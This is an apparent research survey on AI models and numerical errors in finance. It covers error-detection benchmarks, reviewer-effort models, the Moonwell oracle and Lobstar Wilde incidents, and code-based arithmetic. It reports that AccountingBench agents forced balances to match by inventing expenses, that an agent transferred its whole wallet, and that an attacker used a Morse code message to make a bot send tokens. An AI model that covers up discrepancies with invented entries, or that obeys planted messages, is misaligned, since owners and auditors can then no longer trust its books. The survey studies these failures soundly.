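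Claude Sonnet 4 also classified every altered case correctly, but some of the planted errors were easy to spot. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures as in a real report, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 49 of the 62 errors (79.0%), still without a false alarm. Qwen 3's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. Panda did not report complete rounded results for the other models, so most of the recall figures in the table may be too high for real reports.

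The rule-based program tests 15 accounting relations and raises no false alarms, because Panda chose relations that hold exactly in the clean data. On the full set of 1,942 altered cases, with a tolerance of 0.01%, it caught 52.8% of the errors. It found every broken link between statements, but only 31% of the broken sums and 14% of the errors between years. When Panda extended it to 30 relations, it caught every error but also flagged every clean case, because some of the new relations left out items that the cases didn't show.

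With the tight tolerance, whether the program caught an error depended on whether one of the 15 relations included the altered figure, and hardly at all on the size of the error. With a tolerance of 5%, recall fell to 21.5%.

Changes of 0.5% to 20% resemble an early rounding, a missed conversion between currencies of similar value, or a figure taken from a neighbouring line. They do not show how well reviewers catch errors by a factor of 100 or 1,000. One small group of cases has changes above 20%, but Panda does not give their exact size. A reviewer who knows roughly how large a company is may notice a single thousandfold error much more easily than a 2% error. But if every figure in the accounts has the same scale error, the accounts still balance, so checking them against Panda's list of relations would not reveal it.

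### Why flagging everything is no safer than flagging nothing

If 20 of 1,000 sets of accounts contain an error, the odds that any one set does are 20 to 980. A flag multiplies those odds by the reviewer's recall divided by its false alarm rate. Both rates are 100% for GPT-5.5, so its flags don't change the odds, and a flagged set still has a 2% chance of containing an error. The chance is also 2% for every set when a reviewer flags nothing.

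Suppose a finance team has time to examine 100 of the sets. With either of these reviewers, it has to choose them at random and will find two errors on average. Gemma 3 27B misses half of the errors, but the team would find about five by examining 100 of its 215 flags. At its rounded rate, Claude Sonnet 4 would flag 16 sets, all with errors. That estimate is optimistic, because 43 clean cases are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 8.2%. At that rate, it would also raise about 80 false alarms, and the team could still examine all 96 flags.

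A team that checks every set GPT-5.5 flags could find all 20 errors, but it would be reviewing all 1,000 sets and would not need the model. A team with less time gets 49 false alarms for each real error and may well start to dismiss the flags. GPT-5.5's 59% overall accuracy in Panda's comparison is just the share of cases that contained an error.

### Real filing errors and longer documents

Planted errors may differ from the ones companies make. Wang and colleagues used real violations of the XBRL US rules to build 1,102 test cases for 13 models. In the 332 numerical cases, a model received the XBRL files for one financial statement and had to give both the value the company reported and the value it should have reported. The best model, Fin-o1-14B, gave both correctly in 13.9% of cases.

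For most models, 70% to 83% of failures were calculation errors, and finding the reported value was less of a problem. The scores also depend on format. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps, and most of Fin-o1-14B's failures came from not following the required layout. Every numerical case contained an error, so the test cannot measure a false alarm rate. It also does not cover scaling errors.

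*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for units. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors of 15 kinds. GPT-4o wrote the errors and financial experts checked them. To score, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the kind of error. The table gives the results for two of the models. "Correct flags" means the share of a model's flags that were right.

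| Kind of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: correct flags | Qwen3-14B: errors found | Qwen3-14B: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90.0% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 78.7% |
| Conflicting values for one figure | 60.0% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 22.2% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 42.9% |
| All 15 kinds | 67.1% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% |

Both models were far better at finding wrong units than wrong calculations. But in the example He and colleagues give of a unit error, a project to build a drinking water source is planned to take 180 hours instead of 180 days, which a reader can see is wrong without looking at any other sentence. An amount in thousands that should be in millions often looks normal on its own, and FinED-Bench leaves out balance sheets and income statements, where such amounts are common. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in finding errors it had written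 itself.

Models have more evidence of an error when a document contradicts itself. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, mostly financial and economic reports. Of these inconsistencies, 204 were numerical. In one document, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 and the table gives $38,813,163. The models had to list every inconsistency they could find, and GPT-5's lists included the planted one in 64% of documents.

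The team works at Kensho, part of the financial data company S&P Global. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) adds results for newer models. GPT-5.5 found 76% of the planted inconsistencies overall. It found 92% in reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 84% in companies' quarterly reports and 60% in municipal bond disclosures, which are about twelve times as long as the Bureau's reports.

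GPT-5 also listed inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Experts judged more than half of those they examined to be real, and Kensho estimates that the model found about one previously unknown inconsistency per financial document. This is much better than most models did in Panda's test, perhaps because the documents still contained the lines missing from Panda's cases. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that a person needs about four hours to check the tables in a long financial report, so a list of suspected inconsistencies that is right half the time could save a lot of work.

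The FIND dataset excludes errors that a reviewer could detect only with outside information. It would therefore omit a report that uses the wrong scale throughout, but include one where a table in thousands contradicts a sentence in millions.

In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) sort inconsistencies into 11 kinds, one of which covers conflicting units, scales and currencies. They told each model that a short passage contained a conflict and asked only which kind it was. A small model trained for the task was right 61.9% of the time. That could help a firm send each conflict to the right specialist once somebody has noticed it.

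### How much a reviewer decides to check

Reviewers find errors only by looking for them, and how long they look depends on how many they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this with a draft that contains an error with probability *q*. The error takes *κ* minutes to find on average and *R* minutes to repair. If it is missed, it takes up *c* minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above *q*₀ = *κ*/(*c* − *R*), and the best amount of checking is *κ* ln(*q*/*q*₀) minutes.

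In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 10 hours, which makes *q*₀ about 0.85%. For a report with an 18% chance of a unit error, like the earlier example with 20 numbers, the formula gives about 15 minutes of checking, which leaves an error in 0.85% of such reports. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are stops after about 4 minutes and leaves an error in 8.5% of the reports. Counting the time spent on both checking and errors, that reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per report compared with one who checks for the full 15 minutes.

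The model also implies that, as long as *q* stays above *q*₀, a more accurate drafter shortens the review but doesn't make the finished report more accurate, because the reviewer responds by checking less. This holds only if reviewers weigh their time according to the formula, and Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters.

Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked 40 short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and 12 of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a statement at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. When Lijo told it the true error rate of 30%, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5%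 of all the briefs passed review with a wrong figure.

Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In many of these reviews, the model called the 3% error rate unverified but checked nothing. It was partly following its instructions, because at the stated costs a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. A firm that gives an AI reviewer an outdated or understated error rate could get the same result.

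The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed the error. Lijo planted figures from the wrong period or company, swapped digits, and margins calculated from the wrong line, all of which a reviewer can catch by comparing digits. Scale errors could be harder to catch because the reviewer would also need the header that states the scale.

### People as reviewers

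Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 FinED-Bench documents for He and colleagues. About 84% of their flags were correct, but they found only 61% of the general errors, such as impossible dates, and about 45% of the errors that required financial knowledge or reasoning to detect. GPT-4o found more errors of each kind, but more than half of its flags were wrong. A person who checked the model's flags might do better than either alone, though He and colleagues did not test this. Professional auditors might do better than students, especially with more time.

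The students knew they were looking for errors. People who use a model for their own work may be less suspicious. Lijo re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of the consultants without the model, 84.5% reached the correct answer, in 37.7 minutes on average. Of those with GPT-4, 70.6% did, in 30.9 minutes. A third group had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, and 60.0% of them were correct, in 26.2 minutes. Over-trust could explain this pattern, but so could the low stakes of an experiment, which give people little reason to check. Lijo notes that the published data don't show which explanation is right.

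Results from outside finance are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people's judgments of AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate when these contained planted errors than when they were error-free. Reviewers who tend to accept what they read would show this pattern.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), assistance that showed people a model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the change was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper interprets the gap as over-reliance, but the model's wrong answers didn't make people less accurate on average, so the result is weak evidence that the assistance did harm.

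In a survey by the consultancy KPMG (2025), 58% of US workers admitted relying on AI to complete work without properly evaluating the result. The survey covered workers in general, so the share may differ in finance departments, where a second person often has to approve figures.

The most widely quoted numbers for finance come from a vendor, Workiva. Its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* breaks this down into 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident, and says the question was about an annual report. Associations Now (2026) reports that executives were more likely to be very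 confident than the staff who prepare reports.

In the same survey, 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva sells reporting software and presents the gap between confidence and experience as a reason to buy such products. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, since an executive can be somewhat confident in a system that occasionally makes a mistake. The 26% is a share of executives, not of reports or figures. It covers AI errors of every kind, but only those that an audit found, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

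## Errors in deployed agents

Two costly errors from February 2026 are well documented because they happened on blockchains, where anyone can read the transactions. In one, a code change that Claude had helped write left out the last conversion in a cryptocurrency lender's price calculation. In the other, an agent with its own wallet gave away all its tokens. Bookkeeping errors rarely become public, so most of the evidence on them comes from tests.

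### Moonwell's missing exchange rate

Moonwell lends cryptocurrency against collateral. If a borrower's collateral becomes worth too little, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount, and bots compete to do so. Moonwell gets its prices from oracles, which bring outside data onto a blockchain.

One form of collateral is cbETH, a Coinbase token that represents ether and the rewards it has earned. In February 2026, one cbETH could be exchanged for about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price is the product of two rates:

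1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,964 per ether = about $2,200 per cbETH

Moonwell's new oracle left out the ETH/USD rate. Moonwell's incident report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, says the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". It therefore priced cbETH at $1.12, too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

Rekt's *Moonwell* gives the most detailed timeline. The change took effect at 18:01 UTC on Sunday 15 February. Bots started taking collateral in the same block of transactions, repaying about a dollar of debt for each cbETH they took. Four minutes later Anthias Labs, which manages Moonwell's risk, noticed the wrong price and cut the borrowing limit to almost zero.

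The lower limit stopped new loans, but bots could still seize collateral from existing borrowers. Only correcting the oracle would have prevented that, which required a vote and a timelock (a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect) that together take five days. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) says the error "lasted only minutes", but that better describes the response time than the duration of the error.

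Anthias Labs counted 1,096 seized cbETH, worth $2.44 million. Moonwell was also left with $1.78 million of bad debt (loans no longer covered by the remaining collateral), including $1.03 million in cbETH, $0.48 million in a form of ether and $0.23 million in the dollar token USDC. Some users had noticed that the false price let them borrow cbETH against almost no collateral. There were fewer of them than borrowers who lost collateral, but they may have caused more than half of the bad debt, since people who deposit cbETH have little reason to borrow it as well.

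Moonwell later proposed to compensate 181 borrowers for net losses of about $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). It calculated these losses by valuing each seized cbETH at $2,200 and subtracting the debt that the bots repaid. Losses of $2.68 million therefore imply at least 1,218 seized cbETH, 11% more than Anthias Labs counted. The plan covers seizures up to 18 February, so the additional seizures may have happened after Anthias Labs's count.

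The borrowers' losses and the bad debt partly overlap. Suppose someone borrowed $1,000 against one cbETH. A bot repays $1 and takes the token, so the plan records a loss of $2,199. The remaining $999 of the loan becomes bad debt, but the borrower still has the $1,000. Adding the two figures gives $3,198, although the bot gained only $2,199.

The proposal would pay about $310,000 immediately and the rest from Moonwell's future revenue over up to 12 months. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) quotes the proposal's statement that the users "were harmed through no fault of their own".

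### Claude's part in the code

A Moonwell developer submitted the change, and its record lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude co-authored. Rekt also concludes that the AI made the error, but the edits it lists as Claude's don't involve the exchange rate. They fix a data check, avoid setting up the same oracle twice, remove an unused line and add a test that prices are above zero. The published accounts do not establish whether Claude or the developer left out the exchange rate.

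Neither Claude nor anyone else who looked at the change pointed out the omission. GitHub's Copilot, another AI assistant, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none of which mentioned it. Human reviewers approved the code, and Moonwell's token holders cast 99.1% of their votes in favour. Protos reports that the developer's profile showed more than 1,000 code changes in the previous week, or about six an hour around the clock, which would leave little time to check each one.

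Krum Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to Claude's involvement, later softened the criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, Pashov accepted that a senior developer could have made the same mistake and criticised Moonwell for not testing the change rigorously enough. Mikko Ohtamaa of the software company Trading Strategy also blamed the tests, which never checked whether a price was plausible.

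Ohtamaa later gave the code change to Claude and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. The question revealed that there was an error and roughly where to look, so even a correct answer would not show that Claude would have found the error in an ordinary review.

The test Claude added set a minimum price of zero and no maximum, so $1.12 passed. A rule that a new price must be between half and twice the previous one would have rejected it. That rule would also have caught an earlier fault at Moonwell in November 2025, when an oracle valued one token at 1,649,934 ether and left $3.7 million of bad debt.

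Moonwell lost almost $9 million more in August 2026, when an attacker reportedly spent $7 million on a thinly traded token to push up its price, then borrowed against it. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) describes all four incidents as pricing-related, but correct unit conversions would not have prevented the August one.

### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran it on OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents. Strangers had created a token, LOBSTAR, in the agent's honour and given the agent about 5% of the supply. The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to send to people who asked for money.

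On 22 February 2026, somebody asked an agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The request was worth about $320, but the agent sent its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens. HodlFM puts their market value at $441,788 and reports that the recipient sold them all about 15 minutes later for roughly $40,000. The sale probably raised so little because there were too few buyers. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether the tokens are valued at the last market price or at what they could be sold for. In its own post about the mistake, the agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars and described the 4 SOL as "four dollars".

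An X user called Branch suggested one of the two main explanations, a decimal error. Blockchains record tokens as whole numbers of a minor unit, and each token has its own number of decimal places. Branch proposed that the agent meant to send 52,439 LOBSTAR but used nine decimal places instead of six, which made the amount 1,000 times too large. Gadget Review's *Epic Crypto Fail* also presented a decimal error as the apparent cause.

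In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) blames the agent's loss of memory. Its session had crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new session. OpenClaw normally tells an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but that step did not run before the crash. The new session could learn about the gifts from old messages, but it had no record of the 52 million tokens already in the wallet. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, then checked its balance and mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought.

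Pash's explanation fits the facts better because it accounts for why the agent sent all its tokens. Under the decimal theory, an amount 1,000 times too large would have had to equal the wallet's balance by coincidence. A transfer larger than the balance would normally have failed, and a smaller one would have left some tokens behind. Some wallet software might reduce an oversized request to the available balance, but none of the accounts mentions this.

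The evidence for the decimal theory is that 52,439 tokens were worth about as much as 4 SOL. HodlFM valued the tokens at $442, and Branch valued 4 SOL at $366. The match is loose, and the token's price nearly tripled at one point, so it could easily be a coincidence. Branch also described USDC as the token with nine decimal places, but on Solana USDC has six and SOL has nine.

Unlike Branch, Pash had access to the agent's records. However, the post quotes only the crash message, not the steps that led to the transfer, so outsiders cannot confirm the account. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives a third version, in which the agent misinterpreted the request. This version is the weakest of the three because both Pash's account and the agent's post say the agent meant to send a small gift.

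If Pash is right, this was a binding error like those in NumTrace. The wallet held about 52 million tokens, but the agent treated that number as the size of its purchase. It could have avoided the error by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. It could also have checked the price. At about $0.0084 per token, $300 buys about 36,000 LOBSTAR, so the balance was nearly 1,500 times too large to be the purchase.

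A spending cap would have stopped the transfer whichever of these explanations is correct. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing each recorded payment with limits the operator registered in advance, without trying to establish the agent's intent. The paper would apply the same check to a case in which an attacker used a Morse code message to make a bot send about $150,000 in tokens.

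But a dollar cap works only if the price is correct. If the LOBSTAR price had contained an error as large as Moonwell's, the transfer would have appeared to be worth about $225 and passed a $500 cap. A second limit, such as 5% of the wallet's tokens per payment, would not depend on the price.

### Closing the books

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, which tested how well popular models could close a business's monthly books, using a year of data from a real business. Closing the books involves recording the month's remaining transactions, comparing the accounts with bank statements and other records, and carrying the final balances into the next month. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published the results in the summer of 2025, according to Lee's *AI In Accounting*.

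Penrose found that errors built up from month to month. This can happen even if an agent doesn't become less accurate, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. An agent that leaves €4,000 out of an asset account every month will understate assets by €48,000 after a year.

Agents also forced balances to match when they could not explain a difference. Suppose the Dutch pump maker buys a machine for €4,000 and its agent fails to record the payment. At the end of the month, the bank balance is €4,000 lower than the balance in the books. The agent could report the difference and leave it open. If it instead invents a €4,000 expense for office supplies, the books match the bank and debits equal credits, so neither check reveals that profit and assets are both €4,000 too low. A firm can reduce this risk by requiring approval before an agent posts an unexplained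 adjustment.

The AccountingBench models are now more than a year old. Newer results come mainly from software companies that test models on separate accounting tasks. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* tested 19 models across eight areas of accounting work, and none scored above 70%. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, which covers a later round of DualEntry's tests, reports that the best score was below 85% and that open models scored within a point of the best closed ones.

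If both rounds were equally difficult, that is substantial progress. Suppose a monthly close needs one task from each of the eight areas and errors are independent. A model that gets 70% of tasks right would complete about 6% of closes without an error, and one that gets 85% right would complete about 27%. Neither score measures whether errors accumulate over a year, because the tasks are tested separately and an agent's mistakes in one don't carry over to the next.

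DualEntry's examples of failures include a misclassified transaction, an entry that doesn't balance, and a reconciliation whose discrepancy grows slightly each month. Ordinary accounting software would reject the unbalanced entry, but the other two could go unnoticed for months. The reports don't give the proportion of each kind, so the share of silent failures can't be determined from them.

Digits, which also sells accounting software, argues that accuracy "was never the bottleneck" and that the trouble comes from moving data between systems. Each company's conclusion favors its own product. But Digits has a point, because an amount can lose its currency or scale when one program exports it and another imports it.

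### Detection and repair

| Case | What exposed the error | Time to detection | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell | A risk manager's monitoring | Four minutes after the change took effect | No, but Moonwell proposed to compensate borrowers over up to 12 months |
| Lobstar Wilde | The public transaction, which people pointed out to Pash | Soon after the transfer | No, the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes |
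| AccountingBench | Comparison with correct books | Possibly months in a real firm | Yes, with correcting entries, unless someone has already relied on the figures |

The two cryptocurrency errors were discovered quickly, but only after the money had been lost. Bots started seizing collateral on Moonwell in the same block as the faulty price, so even a monitor that reacted within seconds would have been too late for some borrowers. Preventing the losses in both cases required a check before the action. Lobstar Wilde's wallet later recovered to more than $300,000, according to Pash, but only because the publicity increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees.

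Moonwell also had more than four minutes to find its error, because the faulty code had been open to inspection since before the vote. If the original change went through the same five-day process that a correction required, anyone could have found the mistake during those five days, before it caused any losses.

If a bookkeeping agent invents a €4,000 expense and an accountant finds it six months later, a correcting entry can restore the right balances. By then, however, the company may have paid tax on the wrong profit or shown the accounts to a lender. The agent's work therefore needs checking before anyone outside the accounts department uses it, and the monthly close is a natural time to check it.

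### Why incident reports cannot give an error rate

Incident reports are not enough to calculate how often deployed agents make these errors. The reports include only some of the errors, and nobody publishes how many payments agents make or how many price feeds they help to write. Two known errors would be a rate of 0.02% if agents had done 10,000 such tasks, but 0.00002% if they had done 10 million.

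Errors that become public are also unusual. Both February cases involved large sums on public blockchains, and Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers. If the pump maker's agent pays a royalty of €12,155 instead of €1,215,500, the company and the patent owner will probably settle it privately. If neither notices, nobody will report the error. Errors that take longest to find, such as those in bookkeeping, are especially likely to be missing from any recent count.

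Even the reported cases are hard to classify. Lobstar Wilde's transfer could count as a scale error, a binding error or a misread request, depending on which account a database follows. Moonwell's loss counts as an AI error if Claude's co-authorship is enough, but perhaps not if Claude must have written the faulty calculation. The OECD's database summarizes both incidents with AI, so a researcher who uses those summaries to count causes would be relying on a language model's interpretation of each case.

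## Handing the arithmetic to code

Tool delegation means having the model write a program or call a calculator instead of doing the arithmetic in text. Usually, the model picks out the numbers it needs, called operands, and writes a formula or short program that uses them. An interpreter, the software that executes programs, runs it and returns a result, which the model copies into its answer. The model still chooses the inputs and describes the output, even though the interpreter does the calculation.

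In the earlier example of $100,000 saved for 30 years at 7%, rounding the monthly rate to 0.58% lowered the result by more than $9,600. The program `100000 * (1 + 0.07/12) ** 360` avoids that error and gives $811,650, with binary rounding errors far smaller than a cent.

Now suppose the starting amount comes from a pension fund's accounts, which show 100,000 under the header "in thousands of dollars". The fund has $100 million, which would grow to about $811.65 million. A model that overlooks the header writes the same program and gets $811,650 again. The program runs without an exception because its input is a number with no unit, so it cannot detect the missing factor of 1,000.

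### A test on Chinese annual reports

*Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Cognitive Complexity Benchmark to measure how much delegating arithmetic to code helps. It uses 95 annual reports, five from each of 19 Chinese liquor companies. The models received six financial statements from each report and had to give 14 indicators, such as return on equity and free cash flow.

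When using code, a model first listed the figures it needed, turned expressions such as "10 billion" into plain numbers and described each formula in words. It then wrote a Python program. If the program crashed or returned an invalid result, the model could correct it, for up to three rounds. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from this method with that from step-by-step reasoning in text.

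| | Qwen3-235B: text | Qwen3-235B: code | Qwen3-32B: text | Qwen3-32B: code | GPT-oss-120B: text | GPT-oss-120B: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | 59.7 | 67.3 | 40.3 | 48.9 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Simple look-up | 92.6 | 90.5 | 92.6 | 68.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Calculation within one statement | 74.6 | 79.7 | 51.1 | 60.4 | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| Calculation across statements | 29.3 | 42.7 | 12.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 | 59.8 |
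| Answer in currency | 72.6 | 80.5 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Answer as a percentage | 66.9 | 68.6 | 47.1 | 52.0 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| Answer as a ratio | 61.4 | 76.8 | 37.9 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Answer in days | 18.9 | 35.3 | 5.8 | 16.3 | 21.1 | 46.8 |

Code helped most when an indicator combined figures from two statements. It reduced accuracy on the one simple look-up, operating cash flow, which required no calculation. Qwen3-32B found the right figure in 88 of the 95 reports when it worked in text, but in only 65 with code. Zhao and colleagues suggest answering simple questions in text and using code only for complex ones.

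The last four rows group questions by the unit of the answer. Not every error in them is a unit error, since a model can also get a ratio wrong by using the wrong line of the accounts. The two indicators measured in days are how long customers take to pay and how long goods stay in stock. Both divide 365 by a turnover figure, so the arithmetic is nearly identical. Code raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 35.8% to 67.4% on customer payments, but only from 2.1% to 3.2% on stock. An interpreter does both calculations equally well, so the remaining failures must come from the figures or the formula. No model scored above 25.3% on stock, so the benchmark may also define one of the inputs differently from the models.

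Some of the gain from code probably has little to do with arithmetic. The quick ratio is current assets minus inventory, divided by current liabilities, so it takes only one subtraction and one division. Qwen3-235B's score on it rose from 49.5% to 81.1%. Zhao and colleagues explain that models often failed to subtract inventory, and that defining each variable made them include it. A model could also write down its figures and formula and then do the calculation in text, but the team did not test that. Code did not help every model, and GPT-oss-120B's score on the same ratio fell from 55.8% to 40.0%.

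### Calculation engines written in advance

A model that writes a new program for every question can make a mistake in one. Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026), in *CIFQA*, avoid this by writing the programs beforehand. Their system answers questions about fixed deposits, which are bank savings that earn an agreed interest rate for an agreed term. A language model classifies the question, extracts details such as the amount and the dates, and plans the calculation. Separate prewritten programs then look up the rate, count the days, calculate the interest and apply rules such as tax deductions.

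CIFQA scored 95.5% on 101 calculation questions, where an answer had to be within one rupee of the correct amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.7%, Gemini 3 70.3% and GPT-5.3 45.1%, although all three had the formulas and the rate tables. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from handing the arithmetic to code, because Parekh and colleagues write that they used the models' chat interfaces to give them access to tools, but also that the models answered without external computation. If the models ran code, the gap mainly reflects the value of having the banking rules programmed in advance.

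The team also ran the same engines with different language models. The 95.5% came from a 17-billion-parameter Llama model. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 89.6% and an 8-billion-parameter version 68.8%. Since the engines did not change, the 27-percentage-point gap between the best and worst scores must come from how the models read the questions and planned the calculations.

In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, the team switched off individual functions of the engines:

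| Function switched off | Questions it affects | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for periods that cross a year boundary | 25 | 48.0% |
| Rate look-up | 101 | 76.7% |
| Rules for early withdrawal | 13 | 76.9% |
| Division of the term into interest periods | 101 | 84.7% |
| Exact day count | 9 | 88.9% |

Most of these functions encode banking conventions. Suppose a deposit of 1,000,000 rupees earns 7% a year for 90 days. The interest is 17,260 rupees if the bank divides by 365 days and 17,213 if it divides by 366 in a leap year. A program with the wrong divisor runs normally, but its answer is off by 47 rupees, or less than 0.3%.

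Engines only help with the cases their developers foresaw. On questions about patterns across the rate table, CIFQA scored 58.3%, while the three general models scored between 66.7% and 83.3%. On questions about the bank's policies, CIFQA scored 72%, while the general models scored between 88% and 100%.

### Keeping intermediate results

*FinAcumen* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2026) describes an agent whose Python session stays open between calculations. If its first program stores a company's average equity, the next can use the stored value. An agent that starts a new session for each calculation has to copy the number into the new program, and might drop digits or change the scale. But if an agent with an open session stores revenue in the wrong scale, every later calculation that uses the stored value will be wrong too.

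Before answering, FinAcumen runs a final check that the number appears in a source or in a program's output, that the units are compatible and that the format fits the question. The pension fund's $811,650 would pass the first test because a program produced it. The units test could catch the error only if the agent had recorded that the original figure was in thousands. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the final check rejects an answer or catches a unit error.

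Their ablation tests the Python session only together with three other tools: a data look-up, a chart reader and the final check. On the easiest part of FinMMR, a set of financial questions with images, the four tools raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59.2% to 74.1%. Adding a memory of lessons from earlier problems, including cautions about signs and unit conversions, raised it to 81.7%. On a different test, of finding a specific number in a company filing, the tools raised the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter version from 57.5% to 69.3%, and adding the memory raised it to 75.1%. Finding a number takes little arithmetic, so most of the gain from the tools on that test probably came from something other than calculation.

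### The same questions with and without code

The cleanest evidence comes from having a model answer the same questions twice, once in text and once by writing a program. Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* with 11 models and 1,800 questions about fees, interest and payments, based on 27 credit card agreements. When answers within 5% counted as correct, every model scored higher with code, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

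The table adds two older comparisons, one from Tang and colleagues' FinanceReasoning benchmark and one on FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports. The FinQA comparison appears among earlier results in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025).

| Model | Questions | Text | Code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | FinanceReasoning, hard | 65.6% | 83.6% | 18.0 |
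| o1 | FinanceReasoning, hard | 81.1% | 89.1% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FinanceReasoning, hard | 83.2% | 85.3% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | Credit cards | 69.6% | 75.8% | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Credit cards | 70.9% | 76.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | Credit cards | 76.7% | 79.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Credit cards | 77.6% | 79.1% | 1.5 |

Within each set of questions, models that did better in text tended to gain less from code. The gain also depended on the questions. DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.1 points on one set and 5.7 on another, and code slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on FinanceReasoning's easy and medium questions.

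A stricter tolerance helps show whether code is removing rounding errors. When Hiray and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 5% to 0.2%, Llama 3.3's gain from code grew from 6.2 to 8.9 points, as expected if the model often rounded badly in text. GPT-5's gain fell from 2.3 to 2.0 points, so rounding was probably not its main problem. At the stricter tolerance, GPT-5-mini did 1.1 points worse with code.

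Hiray and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-oss-120B. The model had applied the wrong formula or rule in 35, missed a condition in 27 and made a calculation error in only 7; some answers had more than one of these errors. One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. For a balance of $600, a program that only multiplies by 0.02 returns $12 without any arithmetic error, but the customer owes $15.

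### Where errors remain

*Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) counts DeepSeek-V3's errors on 1,147 FinQA questions with and without a system that writes code, searches repeatedly and checks its own answers.

| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Extracting data | 120 | 79 |
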